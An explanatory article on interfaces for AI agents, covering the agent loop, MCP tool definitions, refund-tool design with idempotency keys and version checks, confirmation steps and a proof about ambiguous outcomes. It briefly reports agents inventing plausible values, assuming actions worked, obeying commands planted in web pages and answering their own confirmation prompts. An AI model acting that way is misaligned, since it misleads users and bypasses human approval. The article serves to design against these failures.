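# Software interfaces for AI agents, their reliability and the detection of agent errors

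## How an AI agent operates software

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which the model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. People use agents to fix bugs, look things up in company records and work through web pages. The model only produces text. Another program turns some of that text into clicks, commands or requests, and sends back the results as text or images. The form of the messages in both directions is the agent's interface. These messages are the agent's only evidence of what happened in the software, and often the only evidence available to anyone who checks its work later.

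*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model and a "harness". The harness is everything around the model that gives it input, runs its actions, stores its progress and sometimes checks its work.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows, message by message, how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note of the current folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. A tool is an operation that the model may request, with a name, a description and defined inputs. The model can either write a message to the user or make a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular inputs.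 Here it calls the tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds both the call and the printed file to the prompt, and sends the prompt to the model again. The model can now use the file's text to choose the next step, perhaps an edit. This cycle repeats until the model answers without a tool call.

The loop ends when the model writes something like "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and control returns to the user. As Bolin describes it, nothing in the loop compares that sentence with the files on the disk. A harness can add such a check, but the loop runs without one.

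### Why long lists and long results are costly

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words turned into numbers. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can use in one request, including both prompt and answer. Codex sends the full history with every request, so if each step adds *k* tokens, a run of *n* steps sends about *kn*²/2 tokens in total. A hundred steps of 1,000 tokens each therefore send roughly five million. Providers reduce the expense by reusing the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, but the reused text still takes up room in the window. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar total for one coding model, which averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software repairs.

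Tool descriptions fill part of a model's context window before any work starts. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) puts 58 tools from five common services at about 55,000 tokens. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that the descriptions of all PayPal's tools came to 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token window. Long lists also lead to wrong choices. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool* warns that its Claude models get markedly worse at picking the right tool when there are more than 30 to 50. One remedy is to let the model search for tools instead of giving it the whole list at the start. In Anthropic's internal tests of its own search feature, this raised the accuracy of Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of its successor, Opus 4.5, from 79.5% to 88.1%. These are a vendor's figures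 for its own product, but they show the stronger model gaining less, a pattern that recurs below.

Long results cause the same problem later in the run. If an agent checks which members of a 20-person team overspent on travel by fetching each person's expenses in turn, it ends up with more than 2,000 lines of flights and hotels in its window, when the answer is two or three names. If the model instead writes a short script that fetches the records and does the sums, only the names come back. However, the model then can't notice a strange expense, because it no longer sees the individual lines.

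It is less settled why a fuller context window should make a model less accurate as well as more expensive to run. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model gets worse at recalling what is in the window as the window fills. It attributes this partly to the architecture, which relates every token to every other, so that *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared runs whose history was left alone, compressed or padded out. With the history left alone, the odds of success fell by about a third each time the task doubled in length. Padding lowered success overall but hardly changed that rate of decline, while compression steepened it, so that the odds fell by half at each doubling. These results suggest that a cluttered window does some harm, but that most of the trouble in long runs comes from having many steps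 that depend on one another, and that cutting the history can easily make things worse.

Harnesses shorten the conversation history because the model's context window is finite. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there. Anthropic warns that aggressive summaries can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. For example, a summary might omit an error message that the agent later needs.

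### Four routes into software

An agent can tick off "Buy groceries" on a to-do list in four ways, which differ in what the agent receives back afterwards.

With **screenshots and clicks**, the agent receives a picture of the screen and responds with a mouse or keyboard action. To tick a checkbox using Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, it might request `left_click` at (412, 310), measured in pixels from the top left corner. The harness performs the click and, under Anthropic's instructions, may reply with just "OK". This confirms that the click took place, but the agent needs the next screenshot to see whether it hit the checkbox. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after every step. The great advantage of this method is that it works on nearly anything with a screen.

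The **accessibility tree** is a structured list of a page's elements, with their roles and labels, that browsers build for screen readers and agents can also read. *Snapshots*, a page in the documentation of the browser automation program Playwright, shows the tree of a to-do list. The box beside "Buy groceries" appears as `checkbox "Toggle Todo" [ref=e10]`, and the agent ticks it by requesting a click on `e10`. If the page has changed and `e10` is gone, the call fails with an error that recommends a new snapshot, whereas a click at the old coordinates would have landed on whatever was there by then. The tree is less useful when the page's labels are unclear. In the same example, the box beside "Water flowers" is also called "Toggle Todo", so the agent can tell the two boxes apart only by their positions in the tree. Maps, charts and drawing programs may hardly appear in the tree, and Playwright's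 *Vision Mode* recommends using screenshots for those.

**Typed commands** go through a command-line interface (CLI), the text window in which programmers run programs by name. If the to-do list is a text file, one line does the job:

`sed -i 's/\[ \] Buy groceries/[x] Buy groceries/' todo.txt`

This prints nothing and reports no error, whether it works or finds no matching line in the file, for instance because someone wrote "Groceries" with a capital. The agent has to open the file to find out which happened.

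Finally, the makers of the to-do program can offer **declared tools**, which are operations described for the model's use, perhaps one named `complete_task` whose only input is the task's number. Many such tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes how the model selects a tool. The harness requests a list of tools from each connected program and passes their names, descriptions and input formats to the model, which chooses from that text and the user's request alone. The model does not see the tool's code, so if `complete_task` in fact deletes the task, the model could learn this beforehand only from the description.

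The routes overlap. Playwright offers the same browser through declared tools and through typed commands, and the `shell` tool in Codex is a declared tool whose input is a typed command. No single route is best for every job. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared the command line with declared tools on office-type tasks and found that the command line's advantage was larger on one set of tasks than on another.

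### How an agent differs from a user and from a program

A person who ticks a checkbox by hand also sees the rest of the page change. For example, the page greys out for a moment, a counter drops from two to one, and a red banner appears at the top. An agent sees only what the harness returns. If the banner appears a second after the screenshot, the agent won't see it until it takes another screenshot.

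An ordinary program is just as blind, but it is predictable. Guo and colleagues distinguish agents from fixed scripts, which do not revise their behaviour as their observations change. If a script receives the words "temporarily unavailable" where it expects a number, it will stop or go wrong in the same way every time. An agent can read the words and try again later or find the number somewhere else, which is much of what makes agents useful. But it may also record a plausible, made-up number and continue with the task.

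Agents also improvise in milder ways when nothing has failed. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP tools with typed commands on one software task, and only six of 21 runs kept to the MCP tools that the experimenters had attached. Telling the agents to use those tools did not solve the problem, but removing the alternative did. Agents can also mistake data for instructions because they receive data as prose. Anthropic warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands on a web page even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

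### The agent-computer interface

The idea that agents need their own interfaces can be traced fairly clearly to *SWE-agent*, in which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language-model agents are a new kind of end user, with different needs and abilities from people. They called the interface these agents use the "agent-computer interface" and pointed out that people can ignore clutter on a screen, while a model has to process every word of it. Guo and colleagues credit them with the first experimental demonstration that interface design matters.

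The experiment kept the model, GPT-4 Turbo, fixed and changed the interface through which it used the computer. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from public Python projects, in which a repair counts only if the project's tests pass afterwards. In one condition the model had only the ordinary Linux command line. In the other it also had a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, a search that returned at most 50 results, and an editor that showed the changed lines after every edit and rejected any edit that broke the syntax. On 300 tasks, the model solved 18.0% with these added tools and 11.0% without them, a gain of seven percentage points, or 21 tasks. The paper's headline gain is larger, at 10.7 points, because it uses a command-line agent that had not seen a worked example, while the agent that solved 11.0% had seen one.

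Yang and colleagues then tested changes to individual parts of the interface. Without the editor, the score fell to 10.3%. With the editor but no syntax check, it was 15.0%. Showing whole files gave 12.7%, and showing only 30 lines gave 14.3%, so both too much and too little context lowered the score. A search tool modelled on the search box in human editors, which steps through matches one at a time, scored 12.0%. This was worse than having no special search tool (15.7%), because the agent looked at every match until it ran out of budget. Some of these gaps are small, since three percentage points is only nine tasks. The editor's effect is unlikely to be chance, and it has a plausible mechanism. Edits made from the command line, like the `sed` line above, tend to give no feedback, and mistakes accumulate. Even with the syntax check, an edit's chance of eventually going through dropped from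 90.5% to 57.2% once one attempt had failed.

Much of this special equipment has since become unnecessary, at least for writing code. The same group now recommends mini-swe-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of Python and uses only the command line, and says a lot of the older tools are "not needed at all" with more capable models. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, mini-swe-agent solves 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. This score is not directly comparable with the one above, which is for a different selection of 300 tasks. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* also found that two agents with no MCP tools completed every run, but its task involved a service that already had a mature set of typed commands, and many services have none. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats the agent-computer interface as a stopgap and makes the more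 radical proposal of redesigning software itself for use by machines.

The interface may still matter. According to SWE-bench, scores from two versions of mini-swe-agent may not be comparable, because the newer version takes the model's commands as tool calls, while the older one extracted them from the model's text output. More importantly, a benchmark score measures how often an agent succeeds with a given interface, not whether anyone could have spotted the failures without the benchmark. On SWE-bench, the tests expose a bad repair after the agent has finished. Somebody who sends an agent to update customer records usually has no such tests, and has to rely on what the software returned and how the agent interpreted it. An interface should therefore be judged on whether it leads the agent to the right action and whether it makes wrong actions visible.

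## What an interface for agents contains

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer complaints, and a customer writes that a €24 mug from order A-1043 arrived broken. The agent needs a tool that issues refunds. The simplest version would take an order number and reply "OK", which would usually be enough. The version below has more parts to handle cases where the agent sends a wrong value, a reply goes missing, or someone else has changed the order in the meantime.

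The example follows the 28 July 2026 revision of MCP. In MCP, a tool server is a program that offers tools, and the harness connects to it as a client.

### The definition

Each tool in the server's list has a definition, with the fields that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out. In JSON, a text format that puts named values inside braces, the refund tool's definition could look like this:

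```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Return money for one paid order to the card that paid. Use only when the customer has asked for a refund. For an unpaid order, use cancel_order. Side effect: emails the customer.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "additionalProperties": false,
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason",
                 "expected_version", "idempotency_key"],
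    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
      "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "late", "unwanted", "not_stated"] },
      "expected_version": { "type": "integer" },
      "idempotency_key": { "type": "string" }
    }
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "oneOf": [{ "required": ["refund"] }, { "required": ["error"] }],
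    "properties": {
      "refund": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["refund_id", "state", "amount_cents",
                     "currency", "order_version"]
      },
      "error": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["code", "detail", "retryable"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A tool's name has to be unique only within its server. If a harness connects to two servers that both offer a tool called `search`, the harness has to tell the tools apart itself, for example by adding a prefix to each name.

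Models rely mainly on a tool's description to pick the right tool. *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026) recommends that the description cover when to use the tool, when not to, and what side effects it has. Its example of a bad description is "Updates a user", for an operation that only changes email addresses and also sends a verification message. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. One engineer wrote it, the IETF has not adopted it, and it expires on 1 January 2027.

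The two schemas describe the input and output in a form that a program can check. In the input schema, `enum` lists the permitted values, and `"additionalProperties": false` makes any field the schema doesn't define an error. In the output schema, the `oneOf` line requires a result to contain either a refund or an error, but not both.

### One refund that works and one that fails

The agent has read the order, which was at version 7, and requests the refund. MCP also requires some details about the client and the protocol version, which are left out here.

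```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-1043",
      "amount_cents": 2400,
      "reason": "damaged",
      "expected_version": 7,
      "idempotency_key": "case-5512-mug"
    }
  }
}
```

If all goes well, the server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
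    "content": [{ "type": "text",
      "text": "Refund R-88 of EUR 24.00 for order A-1043 is pending." }],
    "structuredContent": {
      "refund": { "refund_id": "R-88", "state": "pending",
                  "amount_cents": 2400, "currency": "EUR",
                  "order_version": 8 }
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Now suppose that a human colleague had changed the order a minute earlier. The same request gets a different reply:

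```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text",
      "text": "No refund made. Order A-1043 has changed since version 7. Read it again before deciding." }],
    "structuredContent": {
      "error": { "code": "VERSION_CONFLICT",
                 "detail": "Order A-1043 has changed since version 7.",
                 "retryable": false }
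    },
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The status field is `isError`, which is separate from the data. Both replies also have a `resultType` of "complete", which means only that the server has finished answering. `structuredContent` holds the result as data that a program can check, and `content` holds a version for the model to read. MCP recommends repeating the JSON as text in `content` for older clients, although one of its own examples uses a sentence instead, as this example does.

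MCP also has protocol errors, which are returned instead of a result when, for example, a request names a tool that doesn't exist. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page for developers who use its TypeScript library, the model receives tool errors and can recover from them, but never receives protocol errors. The specification is less strict and allows clients to pass protocol errors to the model. An accepted Model Context Protocol proposal reclassified invalid arguments as tool errors, on the grounds that a model that receives the message "must be in the future" can correct a date and try again.

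A refused refund is therefore a successful exchange at the protocol level, so a monitor that counts only protocol errors will miss it. It is still a signalled failure, meaning one marked as a failure in the status field. An unsignalled failure, which comes back marked as a success, is worse and easy to produce. According to Model Context Protocol's *CallToolResult implements ResultInterface*, a page on the PHP library, `isError` defaults to false. A server that catches a crash and returns the words "Payment service unavailable" without setting the field has therefore reported a success.

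### Valid arguments can still be wrong

MCP requires servers to validate every input. If the agent sends `"amount_cents": "24 euros"`, the server rejects the call before any money moves, because the schema requires an integer and the value is text.

Constrained decoding prevents that mistake earlier, while the model is still writing. A model produces one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows. With constrained decoding, software works out which tokens could still lead to text that fits the schema, sets the probability of the others to zero and rescales the rest. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, the new probability is

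*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ<sub>*s*∈*A*</sub> *p*(*s*) for *t* in *A*, and 0 for every other token.

After `"amount_cents":`, the software allows a digit but not a quotation mark, so the model cannot output "24 euros". Unless the text is cut off early, the arguments always follow the schema rules that the software supports.

Arguments that fit the schema can still be wrong. The schema accepts any positive integer as the refund amount in cents, so an agent that should send 2400 can send 24 and refund only 24 cents. A well-formed order number may belong to another customer. The schema alone can't catch these errors, but the shop's server can catch some of them by comparing the request with its own records. For instance, it can refuse to refund more than the customer paid.

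The constraint can also hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose a customer never gave a reason, and the model's probabilities for the `reason` field are 70% for "not_stated", 20% for "damaged" and 10% for "late" (treating each value as one token). If the schema omits "not_stated", the filter removes that option, and the probability of "damaged" rises to 0.2/0.3, or 67%. The shop's records would then show a damaged item, with no sign that "not_stated" was originally the most likely value. A required field should therefore usually allow a value that means "not known".

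Despite the similar name, MCP's "structured content" is data that the server produces, and Model Context Protocol notes that it has nothing to do with constraining the model.

### Repeated requests and changed orders

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request has no second effect. The server stores the key with the outcome, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored outcome without carrying out the request again. An agent needs this because a reply can get lost after an action such as a refund has gone through, leaving the agent unable to tell whether to try again.

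The idea is much older than agents, but the web still has no finished standard for it. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), an IETF working-group draft that reached its eighth numbered revision in October 2026, defines a header for it. MCP has no field for such a key, so the refund tool takes it as an ordinary argument, as the tools in Gaikwad's examples do. The `id` of the MCP request, 41 above, can't replace the key, because *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires a client whose connection broke before the reply arrived to send the request again under a new ID.

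It is safest for the harness to build the key from details that stay the same across attempts but differ between refunds, such as the case number and the item. If the model makes up a new key for each attempt, the server can't recognise the second attempt as a repeat. The order number alone would also be a poor key, since a customer with two broken mugs in one order is owed two refunds. Gaikwad adds that a server should reject an old key that arrives with a clearly different request, and should not store a temporary failure as the final outcome. Otherwise an agent that retries after a brief outage will keep getting the same error until the key expires.

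The version precondition, `expected_version`, protects against other people's changes. Suppose the agent reads the order at version 7, and then a colleague refunds the mug by hand, which moves the order to version 8. The idempotency key does not help because the colleague's refund had a different key or none, so without a version check the customer gets €48. On the web, the `If-Match` request header does the same job by carrying the version the client last saw. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, give its purpose as preventing "lost updates", in which one client overwrites another's work. The server has to check the version and record the refund in a single step, or two requests could both pass the check.

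The reference site http.dev explains that after such a refusal, the client should fetch the current state, reapply its change, and submit again with the new version. Repeating the old request would fail every time, so the error above has `"retryable": false`. The error also leaves out the new version number, because an agent given the number 8 could paste it in and resend without looking at what had changed.

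The server has to look up the key before it checks the version. Suppose the refund succeeds and the order moves to version 8, but the reply gets lost. The agent sends the same request again, still expecting version 7. If the server checks the version first, it returns "No refund made", which is true of the second request but badly misleading about the first. The agent may well read the order again, fail to notice the refund, and issue another under a new key. If the server looks up the key first, it returns refund R-88, and the agent has no reason to issue another.

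The last part of the design is a second tool, `get_refund`, which reads the refund back from the shop's records. It should accept the idempotency key as well as the refund's number, because the agent won't have the number if the reply was lost. Reading the refund back is useful even after a successful reply, since the bank may still refuse a refund that is "pending". It also lets the agent, or a program that checks the agent, test a postcondition, which is a statement about the state of the software that must be true if the action worked. Here the postcondition could be that order A-1043 has exactly one refund for the mug, of 2,400 cents, in the state "settled".

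### Three ways to write an error

Behind the tool server there is often an older web service, which reports errors in its own way. For these services the IETF has a standard format, published as RFC 9457 and described by Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, in *Problem Details for HTTP APIs*. The version conflict would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "https://shop.example/problems/version-conflict",
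  "title": "The order has changed",
  "status": 412,
  "detail": "Order A-1043 has changed since version 7.",
  "instance": "/refund-attempts/9920"
}
```

Programs identify the kind of problem by `type`, which is the same every time it occurs. `instance` identifies one occurrence, so support staff can look it up. `detail` is for people, and under the standard, programs should not extract information from it. Anything a program needs should go in an extra named field. In the standard's example, a customer with a balance of 30 tries to buy something for 50, and an extra `balance` field holds the 30.

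Gaikwad builds on this format and adds the `retryable` field, a delay in seconds and a list of every invalid field with its fault. Gaikwad's reasoning is that models follow sentences such as "try again later" inconsistently, while the harness can act on a field directly. That is plausible, but the draft cites no measurements, and a capable model may do well with a clear sentence. The stronger reason to include `retryable` is that ordinary code can read it, so the harness can block a pointless retry however the model interprets the message.

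| | Model Context Protocol | Nottingham and colleagues | Gaikwad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Published specification | IETF Proposed Standard | Individual's draft |
| What marks a failure | `isError: true` | HTTP status code | HTTP status code |
| What identifies its kind | Text, or fields the server's author chooses | `type` | `type` and a stable `code` |
| Whether to retry | Not specified | Optional delay | `retryable` and optional delay |

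The tool server has to translate between the formats, turning a 412 from the shop's web service into `isError: true`. A developer has to write that translation, and where it is missing or careless, the web service's clear error reaches the agent as a failure with no error signal.

### Refunds that take hours

Some payments take too long for the agent to wait with an open connection. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specifies an optional MCP extension for these. The server replies immediately with `"resultType": "task"`, a task ID, a suggested polling interval and a lifetime after which it may discard the task. The harness then polls the server for the task's status, which is "working", "input_required", "completed", "failed" or "cancelled". If the task is completed, the reply includes the result. The server must store the task before it first replies, so the harness can restart and resume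 polling with the same ID.

The names of these states are easy to misread. "Failed" is only for protocol errors, so a refund that the bank refuses ends as "completed", with `isError: true` inside the result. A harness that checks only the task's state will therefore record a refused refund as done.

A server has to acknowledge a request to cancel a task but doesn't have to stop the work, and the harness may discard its record of the task as soon as it sends the request. An agent that tells a customer a refund has been cancelled may therefore turn out to be wrong, unless it checks with `get_refund`. If the server's first reply is lost, the agent never gets the task number, and it can't look the number up because the July revision removed the operation that listed a server's tasks. The idempotency key solves this problem too, provided that the server returns the existing task when it receives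 the same key again.

Both the client and the server have to opt in to the Tasks extension, and the Model Context Protocol's overview, *Tasks*, notes that support varies by client.

### Previews and confirmations

A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it. In Gaikwad's example, a request to archive a project, sent with a dry-run header, returns a forecast that 14 tasks would close and six people would get a notification. For the refund, the preview could show the amount, the card and the email to the customer. A preview goes out of date when the order changes, so it should include the version of the order it was based on, and the real request should carry that version as its precondition. The shop can only preview what it controls, so it can't predict whether the bank will refuse the refund.

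A confirmation step pauses an action until someone agrees to it. Under the July revision, a server can answer a call with `"resultType": "input_required"` and a question. The client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase gives two intended uses, confirming the cost of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data.

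Such a step doesn't guarantee that a person checks what an unattended agent does, because the server can't see who answers. The Model Context Protocol overview tells client developers to present a task's questions "to the user or model". If the model answers, the agent has approved its own refund, and the server receives the same "accept" as it would from a manager. A shop that wants a person to approve every refund above €200 has to take that approval through a channel the agent can't use, such as a separate page with its own login. Gaikwad also mentions confirmation outside the request as an option.

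Clients can decide for themselves whether to ask for confirmation, partly from hints in the tool's definition. Four hints cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless and whether the tool deals with outside parties. A tool without hints is treated as risky on all four. A March post on these hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains "destructive" as the opposite of "additive". That distinction is awkward for refunds, because a refund adds a record and deletes nothing. An honest programmer could therefore mark a refund tool as not destructive, and a client that asks for confirmation only before using destructive tools would issue the refund without asking.

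The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. According to the same March post, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do limited damage. That is sensible for writing code, but a sandbox can't limit the damage from a mistaken refund, because the tool's purpose is to send money out.

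### How many tools, and who decides the order of steps

The shop may have hundreds of other tools, such as those for stock, shipping and suppliers. Instead of listing them all at the start, a harness can let the model search for them. When the model searches for "give customer money back", the harness compares those words with the tools' names and descriptions and adds the few best matches to the conversation in full. The model can then call them like any other tool.

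The description therefore affects both whether the search finds a tool and whether the model chooses it. If the refund tool's description mentioned only "reversing a settled transaction", a simple search for the word "refund" would miss it, and the agent might conclude that refunds are impossible without any visible error in the run. MCP specifies how a harness obtains the list of tools and how long it may keep a copy, but leaves it to the harness how much of the list the model sees.

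The other remedy for a long list is to have fewer, larger tools. A refund involves finding the order, checking the shop's policy, sending the money, updating the stock and emailing the customer. The shop can offer five tools and let the agent decide how to combine them, or offer a single `refund_order` tool whose code runs the steps in a fixed order. Gaikwad favours combining steps into a single operation when they are common, safe and well bounded, because every extra call is another decision for the model.

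Fixed code also prevents the agent from skipping the policy check, which matters when nobody is watching. But it is less flexible. If a customer wants half the money back and a replacement for the rest, and the programmer didn't anticipate that, the fixed tool can't handle the request, while an agent with the five small tools probably could. A larger tool can also hide partial failures. If the refund goes through but the email bounces, neither "success" nor "failure" is accurate, so the result needs a field for each step. Gaikwad makes the same point about batches, where ten refunds in one call should return ten outcomes.

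A reasonable compromise is to hard-code the steps that must never vary, such as checking the policy before issuing the payment, and let the agent decide whether a refund is the right response.

### What the July revision leaves to each application

The largest change in the revision is that MCP has become stateless. Earlier versions opened a session in which the server could remember previous requests. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. If one call depends on another, the server returns a handle, such as a basket number, and the model passes it back in the next call. MCP's maintainers report that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and use it with other tools. It should also help anyone who checks the run later, since each recorded call includes the handle for the order or basket it acted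 on. But the model now has to copy the handle correctly, and the server should verify on every call that the caller is allowed to use it.

The MCP specification doesn't require most of the refund tool's protections. It specifies the names and locations of `isError` and `structuredContent`, and if a server declares an output schema, its structured results must follow it. But the output schema is optional, and clients are advised, not required, to check results against it. The error codes, the `retryable` field, the idempotency key, the version check, the preview and `get_refund` are up to whoever writes the server, so a tool that takes an order number and replies "OK" also conforms.

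### Web pages

Many shops will never run a tool server, and there the agent has to use the refund page made for staff. How well that goes depends partly on whether the page uses semantic HTML, which means marking each element as what it is. Compare two ways to make a button:

```html
<div class="btn" onclick="refund()">Refund</div>
<button onclick="refund()">Refund order A-1043</button>
```

The two can look identical on the screen, but in the accessibility tree the upper one is typically just text, while the lower one is a button with a name that distinguishes it from the other refund buttons on the page. After the click, a message inside `<p role="alert">` appears in the tree as an alert, whereas a plain box that turns red appears only as a box, since the tree does not record colour. Semantic HTML thus gives a page some of what the schema and the status field give a tool, but it has no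 counterpart to the idempotency key. If the page goes blank after the click, the agent cannot tell whether the refund went through, and clicking again may issue a second one unless the shop's own software guards against duplicates.

WebMCP is a proposal to let web pages offer tools directly to agents. According to PPC Land, the site's developer either registers a JavaScript function as a tool or annotates an HTML form. An agent in the browser can then call a tool such as `request_refund` with named inputs instead of searching the page for a button. The page still runs in the customer's or employee's logged-in browser.

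The proposal is still experimental. *WebMCP* (Web Machine Learning Community Group) is a draft with editors from Microsoft and Google, and it is neither a web standard nor on the official track to become one. *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reported in late August that Chrome was running a public trial from version 149 to version 156, Microsoft's Edge had the feature behind a setting, and Firefox and Safari had made no commitment. The interface had also moved from `navigator.modelContext` to `document.modelContext`, which made most existing guides wrong. Documentation from Chrome for Developers (2026), last updated in October, still describes WebMCP as subject to change.

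WebMCP needs an open browser tab or an equivalent view inside an app. The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support* reports that WebMCP doesn't support headless use, in which a browser runs without a window. That is a limit for unattended work, because agents that run on a server overnight often use headless browsers.

### Promises and behaviour

The server's author writes each tool's definition, and the protocol has few ways to make the tool conform to it. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a programmer describes a tool that lists the open windows of Xcode, Apple's programming environment. The tool's definition declares an output schema with a required `message` field, but its results contained no structured content, which MCP explicitly forbids. The definition alone gave no sign of this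 fault.

The hints are weaker still. According to Model Context Protocol's March post, a server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files, so clients must distrust hints from servers they have no reason to trust. The refund tool could likewise accept an idempotency key, ignore it and pay twice, without any change to its definition. Someone would have to send the same request twice and count the refunds to find out.

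## What theory says an interface must reveal

A refund tool that takes an order number and replies "OK" is callable, meaning an agent can find it, write a valid request and receive a valid reply. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) argues that an agent working alone also needs its tools to be operable, so that it can work out a safe next step when a call goes wrong. The argument is a short piece of logic that applies to models of any ability, including future ones.

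### Two histories that look the same

Let a history *h* be everything that has happened so far, in the shop's systems as well as in the agent's conversation. Write *O*(*h*) for the agent's observation after that history, which is everything the interface has shown it up to that point. Write *S*(*h*) for the set of next actions that are safe after *h*, given the task and the shop's rules. Wang calls a situation operationally ambiguous when there are two possible histories, *h* and *h*′, such that

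*O*(*h*) = *O*(*h*′) and *S*(*h*) ∩ *S*(*h*′) = ∅.

The two histories look identical to the agent, and no action is safe after both.

No agent can then guarantee a correct next step. An agent chooses on the basis of what it has observed, so if the observations are equal, it takes the same action after both histories or, if it chooses partly at random, takes each action with the same probability. Let *p* be the probability that its action is in *S*(*h*), and *q* the probability that it is in *S*(*h*′). No action belongs to both sets, so *p* + *q* ≤ 1, and at least one of the two probabilities is ½ or less. The agent therefore goes wrong at least half the time after one of the histories. This limit also applies to a better model, which may infer more from its observation, because the observation and everything the model learned in training are the same in both histories.

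Suppose the agent is refunding the broken mug through a tool that has no idempotency key, no version check and no way to look up a refund. It requests €24 and the connection times out. The agent should resend the request if it never reached the shop, but not if the shop paid and the reply was lost. It can't tell which happened, so resending may bring the total refund to €48, and stopping may leave the customer without a refund.

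The agent can also hand the case to a person. This is safe after either history, and Wang counts it as correct when the task's rules call for it, so the refund is ambiguous only if the agent has to settle it alone. An agent that works overnight can leave the case for someone to settle in the morning, but it will not have finished the job itself.

The proof doesn't depend on the agent being a language model, so it also applies to a person or program that reads the agent's log the next day. If the log is the same after both histories, neither can tell from it whether the customer got the money.

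### Revealing what happened

One remedy is to make the observations differ. Suppose the shop adds a status query that lists the refunds on an order. The query returns nothing if the request got lost and refund R-88 if the shop paid. The agent can then follow the rule "send again only if there is no refund", and the customer gets €24 in both cases.

A postcondition check works in the same way, but it has to cover everything the task required. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) warns that a check that only confirms that a record exists will pass an action that only half succeeded. A check for "a refund" would pass a refund of 24 cents. The paper's checks can also return "unknown", because many systems take a while to show a change, and an agent that looks too early may mistake the old state for a failure.

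Delay causes a deeper problem when the first request itself is still waiting in a queue inside the shop's systems. A status query then returns nothing, just as it would if the request had been lost. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone cannot solve this problem.

The refund example illustrates the proof. Suppose a procedure relies only on checks and always gets the customer paid within ten minutes if the first request is lost. To do that, it must send a second request within that time. If the first request is instead delayed in the queue for eleven minutes, every check in the first ten comes back empty, just as if the request had been lost, so the procedure sends the second request. Then the first request goes through as well, and the customer receives €48. A procedure that waits longer fails in the same way when the delay is longer.

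A known limit on the delay solves this problem. If no request can stay in progress for longer than Δ, and the shop's records lag behind events by at most λ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then trust the records. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

### Making one action safe either way

The other remedy gives the agent an action that is safe whatever happened to the first request, although the agent still doesn't know what happened. If the first request included an idempotency key, the agent can send it again with the same key. If the first request went through, the shop returns the existing refund, R-88, without paying again. If it got lost, the shop pays once. If it is still in the queue, whichever copy arrives first triggers the payment, and the other only retrieves the outcome. The table shows how much the customer ends up with under each rule; the correct amount is €24.

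| The first request | Stop | Send again | Check, and send again if there is no refund | Send again with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got lost on the way | €0 | €24 | €24 | €24 |
| Went through, but the reply got lost | €24 | €48 | €24 | €24 |
| Is in a queue and goes through later | €24 | €48 | €48 | €24 |

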